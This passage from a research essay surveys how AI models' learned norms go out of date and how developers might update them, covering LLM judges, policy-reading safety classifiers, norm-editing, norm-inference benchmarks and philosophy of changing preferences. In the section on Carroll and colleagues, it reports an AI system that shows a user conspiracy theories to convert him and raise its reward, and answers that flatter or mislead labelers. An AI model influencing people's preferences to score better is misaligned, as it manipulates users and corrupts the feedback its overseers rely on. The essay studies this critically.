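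Small changes in presentation can also alter a verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, and found that this affected every judge it tested to some degree. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria judged at the same time. Adding a rule about warnings might therefore change some verdicts on honesty. Using several judges may not solve these problems. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), panels of different models did not help, possibly because the models made errors in the same places.

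A developer can measure the problem by having the judge label the same pairs under the old rule and then under the new one. Suppose people find that the new rule flips 200 of 1,000 pairs, but the judge flips only 120 of those 200. At that rate, if the judge relabeled the 5,000 affected pairs in the larger dataset, 2,000 would keep the old verdict, four times as many as the medium filter missed.

### Policies that a model learns or reads

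An ordinary safety classifier is never given the policy it enforces. It learns from thousands of examples that people labeled under that policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two alternatives. One is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI uses for its main reasoning models. The model learns the text of the safety policies during training and reasons from it when deciding what is safe. But it learns the version in force at the time, so after a revision it could keep reasoning from the old rules until OpenAI retrained it.

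The other alternative is to supply the policy with each request. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content, then reason about whether the content breaks the policy. They follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. OpenAI says it can change a policy in Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

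This flexibility can take a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than models that reason from a written policy. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every policy right for 46.3% of the inputs, and Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2%. Because one mistake makes the whole input count as wrong, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors.

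OpenAI also used a 2022 moderation dataset whose labels predate some changes in its policies. It adapted one policy to account for the changes, apparently to make the text match the old labels instead of updating the labels, which is the usual fix. This is possible only because the model reads the policy at the time of use.

A developer can also supply examples of past decisions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, report that giving a model relevant examples lets Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared examples with written rules on posts from the social network Bluesky. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the best choice of examples. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches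 most violations and raises few false alarms. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts tested were unsafe, so the two methods may differ more than these scores suggest. For the most advanced models, using examples cost about three times as much as using the written policy. Examples also go out of date like any other label, whereas a developer can update a policy by editing a sentence.

Adding a sentence to a policy doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions, two open models each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to the posts in the test.

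### Does old training outlast a new rule?

The clearest way to test whether a model follows a written rule is to keep the case the same and reverse the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images and 28 policies. A policy for medical education, for example, might allow a nude image that a policy for families would block. The researchers paired a policy that allows an image with one that blocks it, and gave a model credit only if it got both verdicts right. A model that ignores the policy scores zero on this measure, and random guessing scores at most 25%.

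| Model | Correct verdicts | Reversed pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |

Llama Guard 4, a specialized safety classifier from Meta, almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that its predecessors were each tied to one list of harms, first with six categories and later with 13. But the table doesn't show that old training caused the failure, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, did almost as badly. Both may be poor at applying a long policy to an image.

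The Bluesky study provides better evidence, because it compared a Llama Guard model with the general model that Meta had built it from. On the random posts, the general model had an F1 of 0.44 and the safety model only 0.14, and giving the safety model Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. Safety training had apparently made the model less able to follow a different policy, but these scores depend on only about 27 unsafe posts. It's also possible that the training weakened the model's ability to follow instructions in general, rather than biasing it toward Meta's rules.

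More training can undo much of this. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses records of AI agents' actions, such as sending a document, that one policy permits and another forbids. Qwen3Guard, trained on a fixed list of risks, judged 59% of the test cases correctly and caught only 27% of the violations. Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained on about 11,000 examples, many of which changed only the policy or only the agent's behavior. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, but on another team's test it rose less, from 51.6% to 71.8%, so part of the first gain probably came from similarity between the training and test examples.

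Song and colleagues found that the choice of training examples matters more than their number. They trained their model on pairs that put the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and penalized the model unless it rated the image clearly more unsafe under the blocking policy. Without that comparison, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2 on a 100-point scale. A developer whose rules have changed already has the material for such pairs, because it can show a model the same two answers under the old rule and the new one.

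All these studies tested models that judge content. An assistant that can identify the better answer under a new rule may still write the old kind of answer. Researchers could measure this by running the flipped-answer test described earlier, both with and without the new rule in the assistant's instructions.

### Editing a single norm

A developer could instead try to change one norm directly in the model's parameters. Researchers have edited individual facts in language models, such as the city where a landmark stands, by making a small, targeted change to the parameters. A related technique, unlearning, trains a model to stop giving certain answers. Both are attractive for a narrow rule change because they need few examples and leave most of the old training alone.

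Norms are probably harder to edit than facts, because they apply to an open-ended set of requests. An edit that removes the curt refusal to help with shoplifting might leave the same refusal in place for fare dodging. It might also weaken the refusal to explain how to poison someone. The developer would therefore have to test the prompts in the edit, other prompts that the new rule covers, and prompts whose answers should stay the same. Unlearning can also suppress a behavior without removing it, and later training on something else may bring it back.

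### Learning norms from people's reactions

All the remedies so far require someone to notice the change and describe it. An assistant that could infer the current norms from people's behavior would not have to wait for that. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability normative competence and tests it with 48 arbitrary norms that models were unlikely to know from training. One norm required a smiley face in every message, and others replaced a common word with an invented one.

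A small model, Gemma 3 4B, joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning if its message followed the group's norm, and otherwise replied only "No response." The shared reasoning improved the newcomer's answers, so it had a reason to learn the norm. When it could remember only the last ten discussions, it mostly failed to learn the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model.

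The researchers then added a separate component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs:

- The first copied the style of the group's messages directly.
- The second wrote down a rule and then applied it.
- The third modeled what each member believed the norm to be.
- The fourth compared accepted messages with rejected ones.

Direct copying worked best on average, with a success rate of 61%. The approach of writing down the rule first succeeded 63% of the time with the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% and 6% of the time with the other two. Norms that required adding a symbol or phrase were much easier than those that required using a word an exact number of times.

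More troubling, the systems also copied individual members' habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lowercase. The better a system followed the real norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one case the group required a single symbol, but the system inferred a rule that also required a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The researchers call this over-imitation. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying has a downside. To test whether models would also copy less, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The systems kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the share of correct answers and the rate of following the norm both fell by more than half.

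*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with more favorable results. The model plays a newcomer in a simulated café or shop, where a red X marks anyone who breaks a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. After 200 steps, it has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. The researchers then took the eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, these were its easiest norms, and a red X is a much clearer signal than silence.

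GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule. The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other people's, and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed a move was forbidden while other characters made it 173 times without penalty.

Neither study changed a norm partway through, so neither measured how well a model follows a changing standard. In Li and colleagues' study, the stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models continued to break the rule and see the penalty. A model that settles on a belief this early could easily miss a later change. An assistant that over-imitates would treat a passing fashion or one user's habit as something that people in general expect.

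### What each remedy needs

The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Dates | Written rule | Fresh labels | Speed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling by people | Yes, to find the old labels | Yes, or clear instructions | Thousands | Weeks or months, then retraining | The filter misses a whole kind of request |
| Relabeling by a model | Yes, to find the old labels | Yes | Hundreds, to check the judge | Days, then retraining | The judge applies the old standard where the rule is unclear |
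| Training on the policy | No | Yes | Some, for testing | As long as retraining takes | The model reasons from a superseded version |
| Policy supplied at the time of use | No | Yes | Some, for testing | Hours or days | The model overlooks the new rule or can't apply it |
| Editing or unlearning | No | A precise description of the change | Few | Days | The edit is too narrow or spreads too far |
| Inferring norms from reactions | No | No | None, but people must react | Immediate in principle | The model copies behavior that nobody requires |

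A developer can combine these approaches. It could supply a new rule with each request from the first day, relabel the affected pairs over the following weeks, and train the next model on the corrected data. Until the relabeling is finished, it could leave the affected pairs out of training, which would avoid the mixed labels that harmed the sepsis models.

### Dated rules and changing tastes

Five of the six remedies work best when a developer can describe the change precisely. For example, a requirement that an agent list the files it deleted is easy to apply to old examples, because anyone can check whether the list is there. A rule against needless warnings is much harder to apply, because someone still has to decide which warnings are needless, and that judgment is what has changed.

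Even experts find it hard to express their sense of quality as rules. *SoK* describes a study in which practicing lawyers graded answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. The lawyers recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared two answers at a time, but barely did when they scored answers against a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' rankings more closely when it compared answers than when it used the rubric. Rubrics don't always do worse, since a model that used a rubric to compare US exam answers only matched ordinary rubric grading. Still, a developer that replaced its comparisons with a list of rules could lose much of what labelers know about a good answer.

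Labelers also fill gaps in their instructions from their own experience. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some labelers favored answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers could correct this with a rule once they noticed it. A gradual change in taste is harder to notice, because no single answer is plainly wrong.

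Software can help people find gaps in their rules. *When Rules Fall Short* (2026) describes an AI agent for a short-video platform that groups videos by the problem they raise. If a group matches a known problem, the agent revises the existing labeling policy. Otherwise, it drafts a new one. People have to review each draft because the agent can include videos that don't belong.

A developer could do something similar with fresh comparisons of an assistant's answers, then test the draft rule on comparisons it had set aside. Suppose labelers agree with each other on 73% of these. If verdicts based on the rule match the labelers' choices 72% of the time, the rule predicts a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler would, and the developer can use it to relabel older pairs. If they match only 58% of the time, the developer should train directly on the new comparisons and collect more.

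## Which changes should an assistant follow?

Relabeling, discounting and written rules can all make an assistant follow a new standard, whether or not the new standard is better than the old one. A developer therefore needs a way to decide which changes to follow. The decision has minor consequences when labelers grow tired of warnings about rice, but larger ones when institutions change their view of who is ill or a company changes what its assistant may say to a lonely user.

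Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem for a single user. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break the rule she made for exactly this situation.

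### Neither the earlier nor the later self

The later Alice knows more, but the earlier Alice may have been thinking more clearly. The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps explain why neither is an obvious judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people who go through the experiences Paul describes learn what they are like, which they couldn't have known otherwise, and their core preferences and goals change. Falling in love for the first time can do both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's simpler example of the durian fruit. Someone who has never tasted it can hear that it smells like dead rats and still not know whether they will love it.

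In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) considers someone who is thinking of adopting a child. They spend their free time with close friends and at an evening club for disabled adults, and they prefer this to a parent's life. If they adopted, they would come to prefer raising the child. They would know what being a parent is like only after adopting, and by then the adoption would have given them the preferences by which they judge it. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence that they chose well.

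In a draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) explains what is wrong with reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". His point applies to a company that switches its users from long answers to short ones. The invented figures below show how satisfied users are with each style, out of 10, depending on which style they are used to.

| Users are used to | Satisfaction with short answers | Satisfaction with long answers |
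|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 7 | 4 |
| Long answers | 5 | 8 |

After the switch, users rate short answers 7 and long answers 4, and they are glad of the change. But if the company had kept giving them long answers, they would have rated those answers 8. The relevant comparison is between 7 and 8, so the switch made users slightly worse off. The company can't learn this from a survey taken afterward, but it could find out by leaving some users on the old style. Even then, it would have to assume that both groups use the rating scale the same way.

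### Following people as they are now, or as they were

An assistant could follow whatever people approve of now. Its answers affect them, and they may know things that earlier labelers did not. Training methods that discount old judgments are based on the same idea.

But the latest judgment may be temporary. Pettigrew imagines that at 1 p.m. he wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on, he wants to stay for thirty, but by 1:31 he again thinks five would have been best. An assistant that followed his latest wish at 1:05 would serve a preference that he rejects both before and after. A defender of this position could reply that the assistant should wait and follow only changes that last. That would keep it from acting on temptations, but someone can also deliberately cause a lasting change.

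Keeping the standard held at training protects people against both. Alice could bind her later self, as she wanted, and nobody could change the assistant's conduct by influencing its users. Pettigrew discusses a similar view of rational choice, in which people choose the plan that best serves their present preferences and then stick to it. He objects that someone who made a plan for their whole life could never act on a new preference, and he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

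The position is easier to defend for a short list of rules. A developer might make the rule against explaining how to poison someone permanent, because dropping it by mistake would do far more harm than keeping it too long. That argument doesn't apply to rules about tone or most medical advice.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to give every self a say. He compares a person to a company whose chief executive changes over time. Whoever is in charge decides on behalf of all the selves, using a weighted average of their values:

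value of an outcome = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is how much one self values the outcome, and each α is that self's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Pettigrew averages only values. He takes beliefs about the world from the present self alone, since they should already take account of what earlier selves knew. An assistant built on this view would give no weight to superseded factual beliefs but some weight to superseded values.

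Pettigrew thinks a past self's wishes can deserve weight because of the sacrifices that self made. In one of his examples, Blandine gave up time with friends to practice music and study, so that she could support herself while playing in a band. Then her values changed, and she now wants to study physics. She owes her university place partly to a self who wanted something else, and Pettigrew thinks this gives her some obligation to consider that self's wishes. He also gives more weight to selves who share the present self's memories, beliefs and values. By contrast, the discount factor used in training sets weights by age alone.

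The weights given to present and future selves often decide the result. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose the present Fernando values the donation at 10 and the portraits at 4, and the retired Fernando values them at 2 and 9. With weights of 0.6 for the present self and 0.4 for the retired one, the donation wins by 6.8 to 6.0. With equal weights, the portraits win by 6.5 to 6.0.

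Burri objects that the theory's requirements of rationality don't settle which weights to use. Pettigrew's preference for selves close to the present one favors the donation. But Burri's Fernanda wants portraits now and expects to become more generous, and in her case the same preference awkwardly favors committing to the portraits. One could give more weight to morally better selves, but then the moral judgment largely determines the answer and the averaging adds little. In Pettigrew's defense, Burri doubts that decision theory could offer much better guidance. A developer using the formula does at least have to state how much weight it gives to earlier standards.

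### Changes that people would endorse on reflection

An assistant could instead follow only the changes people would endorse after thinking about them. The kidney-allocation researchers recommended something similar when they distinguished changes caused by reflection from those caused by fatigue. This position assumes people can judge their own preferences, and it doesn't require the developer to know which preferences are best.

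Pettigrew discusses two ways of applying it. One is to ask which preferences a person would prefer to have. A man who values only serious conversation, for example, may wish that he cared a little more for jokes. But these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. Someone who adopts a child comes to prefer being a person who puts the child first.

The other is a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for "nudges", which steer people's decisions without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it influenced are happy with both their decision and the method used, once they know what that method was. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The new parent loves the child, learns what the government did and is grateful. The nudge passes the test, although it seems incompatible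 with the person's autonomy.

Requiring people to agree to the change beforehand as well would exclude this case, but it would also exclude many changes that people undergo freely, because they can't endorse in advance what they don't yet value. It would be better to require that they agree beforehand to the method. Someone who can't predict whether they would enjoy being a parent can still say that they don't want anyone to use subliminal messages to determine whether they do.

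### Whatever a fair process adopts

These positions barely address what to do when people disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into an account based on fair processes. They criticize two common aims for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give too little guidance when an assistant's actions affect several parties and neither adequately accounts for the need to justify those actions to the people affected.

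One view is that an assistant should follow a new standard when a fair process has adopted it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares such a process with democracy and calls for principles that come from fair public deliberation and have people's active support. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, defends contractualism, a related position that justifies rules by what the people they affect could agree to. A fair process is attractive because people can accept a decision they voted against if they were heard and can try to change it later.

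Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. It is also unclear whether any developer has such a process. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that where people reasonably disagree about morals, crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give an assistant's answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

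People can often recognize an unfair process even if they can't define a fair one. Few would defend a decision made in secret, or one that excluded everyone it affected. This can rule out some changes, but it doesn't settle what to do about the many that came about through a process that was fair in some ways and unfair in others.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues extend ordinary reinforcement learning, which describes a situation by its possible states, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each state, and a reward for each step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so an AI system can influence the standard by which people judge it.

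In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, so each later one scores 100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, five exposures total −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, and influencing him is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, but once converted he would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

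They compare eight objectives that a developer could give the system.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to old preferences |
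| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Can still reward quick influence, and limits what the AI can do |
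| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward and final reward both resemble following the latest judgment. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary preference training to final reward because labelers judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them can change their judgment and so lead them to prefer it.

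Initial reward resembles keeping the standard people held when the assistant was trained. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Periodic retraining might not help, because Charlie may just repeat his old preference by the time the chatbot is retrained.

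An AI system that serves a person's initial preferences can still push them toward different ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. The assistant persuades him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted it.

Shorter planning helps in some cases and hurts in others. A system that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out slow forms of influence, and it may stop before influence increases its reward. But it also misses delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, attracts users today but makes them trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues study longer plans for real-time reward in a simple setting, where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if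 the person could be more satisfied on average after the change than is possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then excludes any policy if another allowed policy is better under some of those sets and no worse under the rest. None of Bob's possible selves ends up worse off, but because they disagree completely, the system can only do nothing.

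Carroll and colleagues use toy examples and assume that the system knows how people's preferences develop. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since better knowledge wouldn't remove the difficulty. They also point out that the mathematics can't show whether influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a man who hates exercise until someone talks him into it, and many people would approve of that. To tell the two cases apart, one needs to know how the change came about, and it helps to ask who made it, why, whether the people affected could object, and whether anyone can undo it.

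### The American diagnostic manual in 1973

In December 1973, the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who drafted the proposal, argued that a mental disorder should regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function, and that homosexuality in itself did neither. There was also older evidence against the diagnosis. In the 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to gay and heterosexual men who were not psychiatric patients, and experts couldn't tell from the results which men were gay.

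The people most affected had no vote, but gay activists disrupted the association's meetings from 1970 and later won a place on the program. Opponents of the change could also object, and in 1974 they forced a referendum in which about 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. The manual kept versions of a narrower diagnosis, for people distressed by their orientation, until the association removed the last one in 1987.

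The activists' pressure won a hearing for arguments that anyone, including psychiatrists who disliked the protests, could examine. Critics complained that protest and a ballot had decided a medical question. The association could have restored the diagnosis if the arguments had proved wrong, but it had no way to undo the harm to people who had lost jobs or undergone treatment because of the diagnosis.

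The case also shows a limit of the term "outdated label". A psychiatrist who diagnosed a healthy gay man with a mental disorder in 1972 applied the manual correctly, so the label was right under the standard of its day. Most people would now say it was wrong even then. Records can show whether a judgment followed a standard, but deciding whether the standard was right takes a separate argument.

That argument affects how much weight the old view should get. Pettigrew treats values as a person's own, so earlier ones can still count. But he notes that if values were beliefs about what is objectively good, a person's present beliefs would already reflect whatever was sound in the earlier ones. So if the old diagnosis was a mistaken belief about illness, an assistant has no reason to give it any weight.

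### A profitable rule and a divided profession

Suppose a company sells advertising in its assistant. To raise revenue, it tells labelers to prefer answers that end by hinting at something surprising, because users then stay longer. The company makes this change alone, and users don't know about it. It could withdraw the instruction in a day, but by the time it did, some users might have grown used to long conversations and rate the new answers highly.

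The company's motive alone doesn't determine whether an assistant should follow a change. Another company might cut needless warnings because it is losing customers to a competitor. It also acts for money, but it can openly tell users that shorter answers save them time. The advertising company has no similar reason to offer. The same distinction applies to political pressure. An elected government may have good authority to require clearer warnings about medicines, after a public debate and with a right of appeal. A private demand that an assistant stop mentioning a scandal involves no public debate or right of appeal, even if the company turns it into a dated, published rule.

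Institutions can also disagree for years. The World Health Organization (WHO) still listed homosexuality as a disorder in the ninth revision of its disease classification, which came into use in 1979. Its member states did not approve a version without that diagnosis until 1990. For more than 16 years, whether an otherwise healthy gay person counted as ill depended on which of the two psychiatric texts one consulted. That conflict is harder to resolve than the one between American hospitals' two definitions of sepsis, which serve different purposes, so a hospital can use each for its own.

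The table shows how an assistant would probably have acted on each of the five positions.

| Position | 1973 revision | Profitable rule | Disagreement with the WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest judgment | Adopts it | Adopts it | Might restore the diagnosis in 1979 |
| Keep the standard held at training | Keeps the diagnosis | Ignores the rule | Keeps the diagnosis |
| Weigh past, present and future selves | Depends on the weight of the past | Depends on how much weight future users get | Depends on the weights |
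| Follow changes endorsed on reflection | Probably adopts it | Rejects the rule if users must agree to the method beforehand | Depends on whom one asks |
| Follow a fair process | Probably adopts it, though patients had no vote | Rejects the rule | Has no single process to follow |

An assistant that kept its original standard would handle the profitable rule best and the 1973 revision worst. Requiring every possible self to agree, as ParetoUD does, would also have blocked the 1973 change, since a psychiatrist committed to the old view would have objected. The fair-process view handles both cases better, but it isn't enough on its own when two recognized institutions disagree.

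An assistant doesn't always have to settle such a disagreement. If a hospital clerk in 1980 had asked how to code a record, the assistant should have followed the hospital's classification. If a gay man had asked whether he was ill, it should have told him that the authorities disagreed and explained the evidence. A compromise between the two texts would have helped neither of them. When the assistant has to act, it should consider which mistake people could undo. A man could still have asked for help if he wrongly went without the diagnosis, but he might have lost his job if he wrongly received it.

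### Measuring moral progress

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to create a way to measure how well AI systems track and predict moral change. They worry that assistants trained on today's judgments will preserve today's moral mistakes, and want training methods that learn from how people's values have changed in the past.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each of nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's texts. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using conversations chosen to contain no moral views. The resulting 18 models represent people of the past. To compare values, the researchers asked a model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and turned its answers into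 a profile of 19 numbers. They measured how similar two profiles were by cosine similarity, which is highest when both have the same pattern.

The benchmark has three tasks, and each step in them is a century:

- In PG-Follow, a model receives the preferences of each century in turn and has to match them.
- In PG-Predict, it receives the same preferences but scores better for matching later centuries.
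- In PG-Coevolve, the model also influences the stand-in for people, which the researchers train on the model's outputs. The score depends on how closely the stand-in's values match those of later centuries.

The researchers tested retraining the model on each new century's preferences, and extending the trend in past preferences and training the model on the forecast. They tried each approach with DPO and with training through a reward model. The table gives the better result where they tried two variants. Higher scores are better, but scores aren't comparable between tasks.

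| Task and training method | Retrain each century | Forecast one century ahead | Forecast two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow, reward model | 4.28 | 6.24 | 6.75 |
| PG-Follow, DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| PG-Predict, reward model | 23.25 | 27.16 | 29.49 |
| PG-Predict, DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| PG-Coevolve, reward model | 38.65 | Failed | Failed |
| PG-Coevolve, DPO | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

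Forecasting had no consistent advantage, and with DPO, plain retraining did slightly better even on the task designed to reward prediction. The failures occurred because training left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and draw only hypotheses from them, including that DPO may be the better basis for methods of this kind.

The benchmark's definition of progress matters more than these scores. For each century, the PG-Predict score adds the model's best match with that century or any later one. A model that perfectly matches the 21st century gets full credit for every century in the sum, while one that perfectly matches the 15th gets full credit only up to the 15th. The score therefore treats later values as better, although Qiu and colleagues say that they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. If a later century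 had become crueler, a model that anticipated the cruelty would have gained points. A model that held 21st-century values from the start would get the maximum score without predicting anything.

A step of a century is also too long for most of the changes an assistant will meet. The American manual listed homosexuality in 1952 and removed it in 1973, so both decisions fall within one step. The texts are almost entirely in English, and legal documents make up about two-thirds of them by length, so the profiles may partly reflect how lawyers wrote. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and report that their models had limited success reproducing historical trends in values. That limited success is unsurprising, since Llama 3 had learned from a great deal of modern text before they trained it on older writing.

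Later work has turned from historical text to models of how people and assistants change together. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue against freezing people's preferences, citing Paul and Pettigrew. They also describe a proposal by Kanwal and Tran (2026) to guide how a user's preferences develop, so that they stay coherent and grounded.

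Tomašev and his co-authors simulate a population in which, at any given time, one set of values brings people the most benefit in their society. They don't claim that these values are morally right, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral duty. An assistant that helped its users fit in would still have served some of them badly. For example, an American psychiatrist in 1960 fitted in better by accepting that homosexuality was a mental disorder than by disputing it.

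## Can assistants hold the human standard in place?

An assistant that lags behind people's standards may also slow the change in those standards. People ask assistants for advice, and the answers can influence what they approve of. If the answers reflect views from several years ago, some users may keep those views longer than they otherwise would. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which people's values stop adapting because the systems they use keep leading them back to earlier values.

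### A model of users and their assistants

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built their simulation to study this risk. Each simulated user has a personal assistant, and the model tracks three things:

- E, the environment, is the set of values that would currently serve people best in their society.
- V is the user's own values.
- M is the assistant's estimate of the user's values, based on past conversations.

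The full model has 60 dimensions and includes random exploration and the influence of friends. Without those two, the changes at each step are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Learning from experience moves the user a fraction w of the way to E. Meanwhile, the assistant pulls the user toward M with strength α and moves M a fraction λ of the way to the user's current values. Because M is a running average of the user's past values, the assistant always pulls the user back toward them.

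Suppose E moves in one direction at a constant speed. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. It is easiest to measure these distances in steps of drift, where one step is how far E moves in one step of time. For M to keep pace, λ(V − M) must equal one step, so the assistant trails the user by 1/λ steps. It therefore pulls the user back by α/λ at every step. Learning has to make up for that pull and also cover the new step of drift, so w(E − V) = 1 + α/λ. This gives

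user's lag = (α + λ) / (λw)

assistant's lag = (α + λ + w) / (λw)

With the default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the assistant is 10 steps behind the user and pulls the user back by one step each time. The user's learning then has to supply two steps of movement, one to offset this pull and one to keep up with the environment. With w at 0.05, it does so only when the user is 40 steps behind the environment, which puts the assistant 50 steps behind it. Without an assistant, the user would be 20 steps behind, so the assistant doubles the user's lag.

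| Setting | User's lag in steps | Assistant's lag in steps | Steps for the user to close 90% of the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 20 | No assistant | about 45 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 40 | 50 | about 100 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.02 | 120 | 170 | about 320 |

An assistant that updates slowly does far more harm, as the last row shows. One that adopted the user's current values at every step (λ = 1) would leave the user only 22 steps behind. A step has no defined length in the model, so these lags can't be converted into years.

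### Recovery from a sudden change

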